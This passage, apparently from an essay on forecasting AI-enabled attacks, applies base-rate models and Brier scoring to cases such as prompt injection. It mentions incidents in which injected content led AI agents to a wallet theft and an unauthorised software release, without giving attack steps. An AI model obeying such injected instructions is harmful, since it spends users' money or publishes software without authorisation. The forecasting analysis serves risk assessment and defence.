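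Unreported attacks do not necessarily change the forecast of a *confirmed* case. If investigators recognise only half of all patch attacks, half are missing from both the record used to make the forecast and the record used to score it, so the forecast stays at 10%. The chance of any attack, confirmed or not, would be about 17%.

The gamma method assumes that the event will happen eventually. The formula with *p* and *G* allows for attacks that never happen, and gave 5% or less after nine years. Few criminals have any reason to put a patch on a road sign, so the lower figure deserves some weight. A forecaster who also expects more driverless vehicles could reasonably record 7%.

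The same method would have done badly on prompt injection. By the end of 2025, indirect prompt injection had led to no confirmed theft or sabotage in the 3.3 years since prompt injection was named. A Gamma(0.5, 0) prior would have given a 12% chance of a case in 2026, and the unauthorised release at Cline came that February. A forecaster who expected agents to give attackers ten times as many targets in 2026 as in an average earlier year would have said 50%. The factor of ten is easy to choose in hindsight, but the number of agents that could spend money or publish software was visibly growing, so elapsed time was a poor measure of how many targets attackers had.

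### Second example: a million-dollar injection

Prompt injection has already caused harm, so the useful question is how large the harm will get. For example, the question proposed earlier is whether, by the end of 2027, the AI Incident Database will list a confirmed theft of at least $1 million committed that year through indirect injection.

The only publicly known theft of more than $100,000 was from Grok's wallet in May 2026. Whether the attack was indirect is debatable, since the attacker wrote to Grok itself, but it is close enough to count. That makes one event in the 0.92 years from January to early December 2026. The forecast also needs three multipliers.

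- *q* is the share of thefts above $100,000 that reach $1 million. Losses from crime tend to have a long tail, in which the share above a sum *x* is ($100,000/*x*)^*α*. If *α* is 1, *q* is 10%. One theft cannot reveal *α*.
- *m* is growth. Google's count of malicious web pages rose at a rate that would triple it in a year, so *m* is 3, although a planted page is a long way from a theft.
- *c* is the chance that a theft of this size gets into the database with a confirmed loss before the deadline. If the company or a court confirms 60% of them, and entries take three months on average to appear, about a quarter of the year's thefts will miss the deadline, and *c* is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

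With a Gamma(0.5, 0) prior, the chance is

1 − [*T* / (*T* + *qmch*)]^(0.5 + *k*) = 1 − [0.92 / (0.92 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.45 × 1)]^1.5 ≈ 19%.

The starting count already leaves out thefts that stayed secret, so a further discount for secrecy would be a mistake.

| Change to the assumptions | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| No growth in 2027 | 7% |
| A longer tail (*α* = 0.5) | 44% |
| Threshold of $100,000 | 74% |
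| Net instead of gross losses | 7% |
| Clock starts in September 2022 | 5% |

The wording of the question affects the forecast as much as the forecaster's beliefs do. If losses are counted net, the theft from Grok's wallet falls below $100,000 and *k* is zero. Two forecasters with the same beliefs could publish 19% and 7% because they read "loss" differently. The last row shows the error from treating 2023 like 2026, even though hardly any agent could spend money in 2023.

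### How earlier predictions turned out

Gartner predicted in 2019 that 30% of AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples. The deadline has passed, but nobody can score the prediction. *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (Hiter, 2021) misreported it as 30% of *all* cyberattacks, as did Apruzzese and colleagues. That version was far too high if only computed attacks count, because researchers know of only a handful of malicious cases even now. It may have been right if handmade evasion also counts, because spammers use it routinely.

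The original wording is no easier to check. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* cites a Gartner finding that 41% of organisations had experienced an AI security incident. Of those incidents, 60% were data compromises by insiders and 27% were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. The 27% could include both stolen passwords and poisoned datasets, so it is consistent with almost any share for the three methods Gartner named.

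Companies' worries were no better a guide to which attacks would cause real-world harm. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about poisoning. Poisoned web data is still among the attack classes with no confirmed harm.

Gartner's newer prediction about AI agents has a similar problem. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) expected over half of successful attacks on agents to exploit "access control weaknesses and prompt injections" by 2029. Gartner's *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026) says over half will exploit access control issues, with prompt injection as "a primary attack vector". Gartner's *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* describes the attacks as using prompt injection to exploit access control, and changes "by 2029" to "through 2029". Suppose that,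 of ten successful attacks, three exploit only weak access control, three exploit only prompt injection, two exploit both and two exploit neither. The share that counts is 80% if either weakness is enough, 50% if access control is required, and 20% if both are required, so the prediction comes true only on the first reading.

Gartner's April forecast (2026) is better because it includes a baseline. Gartner expects 15% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025, and 25% to have at least five minor ones by 2028, up from 9%. If major incidents occur at random, the increase from 3% to 15% implies a fivefold rise in their rate over four years. But Gartner's announcement did not define "major" or "minor", so nobody else can repeat the count.

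Other Gartner predictions can be checked soon. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI agents would halve the time it takes to exploit exposed accounts. *Gartner预警：2028年四分之一安全漏洞源于智能体滥用* (张, 2026) reports Gartner's prediction that by 2028 a quarter of company security breaches will trace back to the abuse of AI agents. Gartner sells advice to companies deciding what to buy, and its August announcement was mainly about the market for securing AI, which it expects to reach $4.8 billion in 2027. The predictions may still be right, but a buyer should want to see how accurate the earlier ones were.

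Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published in April, predicted that attempted prompt injections would grow in scale and sophistication "in the near future". The injection tools, fraudulent invoices and poisoned repositories reported later in the year support this prediction, but almost any growth would have made it true. Since Google can repeat its scan, it could instead forecast whether the February 2027 archive will contain at least twice as many malicious injections as the February 2026 archive.

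*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) divides its forecast into three periods: 0–6, 6–18 and 18–36 months. Its predictions for the last period include criminal services packaging agents' work for sale and more attackers being able to run campaigns with many steps. The reasoning is sensible, but the forecast has no probabilities or thresholds, so it is hard to see what could prove it wrong.

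### Too slow about AI, less so about its effects

In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI's abilities in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18.

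Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He mistakenly assumed a pace halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He also made the mistake of treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, although it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

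Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress in hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some forecasters have instead overestimated AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised the figure to about 75%, which means that the progress they expected in 12 months takes about 16 months.

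AI abilities came sooner than expected, but Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Exploitation depends on both abilities and economics, so the early arrival of abilities doesn't justify raising every forecast about AI attacks. A forecaster should be quick to assume that attackers *could* do something, especially if it involves hacking, but should still ask separately whether they would gain by it.

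### What expert panels are asking

Most panel questions about AI and security concern far larger harms than a robbed wallet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast financial losses from cybercrime, among other things. The institute also runs a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast similar risks, including harm from cyber incidents. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models gave a median 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. The human experts' forecast for the same risk was 0.3%.

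Another panel gave much higher numbers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, including weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimated chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if nothing changed. The threshold for catastrophe was far lower, at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even so, if the 18 risks were independent, 10% each would mean an 85% chance of at least one such catastrophe by late 2030. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower, but few people plan their lives as if it were anywhere near that. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They are more useful for ranking the risks than as starting probabilities.

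Breaking a question into parts helps show where forecasters disagree. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* separates attackers' capability, their willingness to act and the resulting damage. In its small survey, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI able to help build one was widely available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) builds nine broadly similar models, using estimates from both language models and human experts.

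Language models can serve as inexpensive panellists. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a panel of language models came within 5 percentage points of a human panel on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. This shows that the models can imitate expert judgement, but not that the judgement is correct. The gap between the two human panels is also a reason not to trust either one to the nearest percent.

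Public forecasting sites are a patchy source of forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a relevant question but has since closed, and only its archive remains. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets cover few questions and often have settlement rules that can be gamed. He reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, so a security team could try either worked example on one at little cost. But these forecasters, like humans, tend to underestimate AI.

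### Scoring with the Brier score

The archived RAND question shows how scoring works. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) concerned critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026, and 67 people made 327 forecasts. The Brier score of a forecast *f* is

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave this question 10% would score 0.01 for a "no" and 0.81 for a "yes". One who gave 50% would score 0.25 either way.

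Forecasters get their best expected score by publishing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the true chance is *r* but publishes *f*, the expected score is *r*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *r*)*f*². Its slope with respect to *f* is 2(*f* − *r*), which is zero only when *f* equals *r*, so overstating or understating the chance makes the expected score worse. A security vendor that believes 20% but says 60% to get attention adds 0.16 to its expected score.

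A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September, so the forecast scored 0.90. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so this miss looks like bias only because Todd lists a run of similar ones.

Rare events are also hard to score because a forecaster who always says 0% does almost as well as one who gives the base rate. Suppose that one of 20 attack classes reaches stage 4 in a given year. Forecasting 0% for all 20 gives an average Brier score of 0.05, and forecasting the base rate of 5% for all 20 gives 0.0475. A forecaster who gave 50% to the right class and 2.5% to each of the others averages 0.013. Scores are therefore best compared with the base-rate score, and this forecaster's is 72%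 lower. The logarithmic score, −ln *f* for an event that happened, penalizes false confidence more heavily. If the event happens, forecasts of 5% and 0.1% get logarithmic scores of 3.0 and 6.9, while their Brier scores are 0.90 and nearly 1.00.

### Four objections

Six attack classes, three of which led to harm, are too few for precise forecasts. Even if they were a random sample, the share of classes that end in harm could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%. The small sample is a good reason to publish ranges and distrust precise figures, but a weaker reason not to forecast, because a company that decides whether to pay for robust training is acting on some probability even if it never writes one down.

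Conditions also change. In *Vulnerability Forecasting*, Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020) predicted the number of new CVEs a year ahead to within 3% on average, but this was a large total, and it was easier to predict than the next month's. They found new products hard to predict and identified sudden steps in the yearly totals around 2005 and 2017 as a challenge. The AI-driven surge of 2026 looks like another such step. A forecaster can shorten the horizon and count exposed systems instead of years, as in the worked examples, but no method will predict from the old data when the next step will occur.

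AI may be making attacks easier so quickly that past rates are a poor guide to future ones. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that attackers will benefit first, because AI reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack takes. How much to raise a forecast to account for this should depend on what has been holding the attack back. Computed evasion of filters has gone 13 years without a confirmed criminal case, which gives about a 7% chance of one in the next two years with a Gamma(0.5, 0) prior. The main obstacle there is the effort required, so it is reasonable to triple the hazard, which raises the chance to 17%. For patches on road signs, the main obstacle is the lack of a motive, and making patches easier to produce would not supply one.

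Finally, a warning can prevent what it predicts. Bunq fixed its assistant after the two-cent test, so a forecast of theft by that route would have looked like a false alarm. Publishing a flaw can also prompt an attack, as it may have done at Cline. Forecasters can account for both effects by giving separate probabilities for different conditions, such as whether the flaw is fixed. If the chance of a theft is 10% with a fix and 30% without one, and the chance of a fix is 80%, the overall chance of a theft is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%.

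Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. He also points out that these forecasts do not measure cause and effect. Companies may install a defence because attacks are already rising, in which case thefts could be more common among those with the defence even though it works. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur, which can be checked only if there is one. Similarly, in the bank's case, only the forecast whose condition came true can be scored, and the other should be set aside however plausible it still seems.
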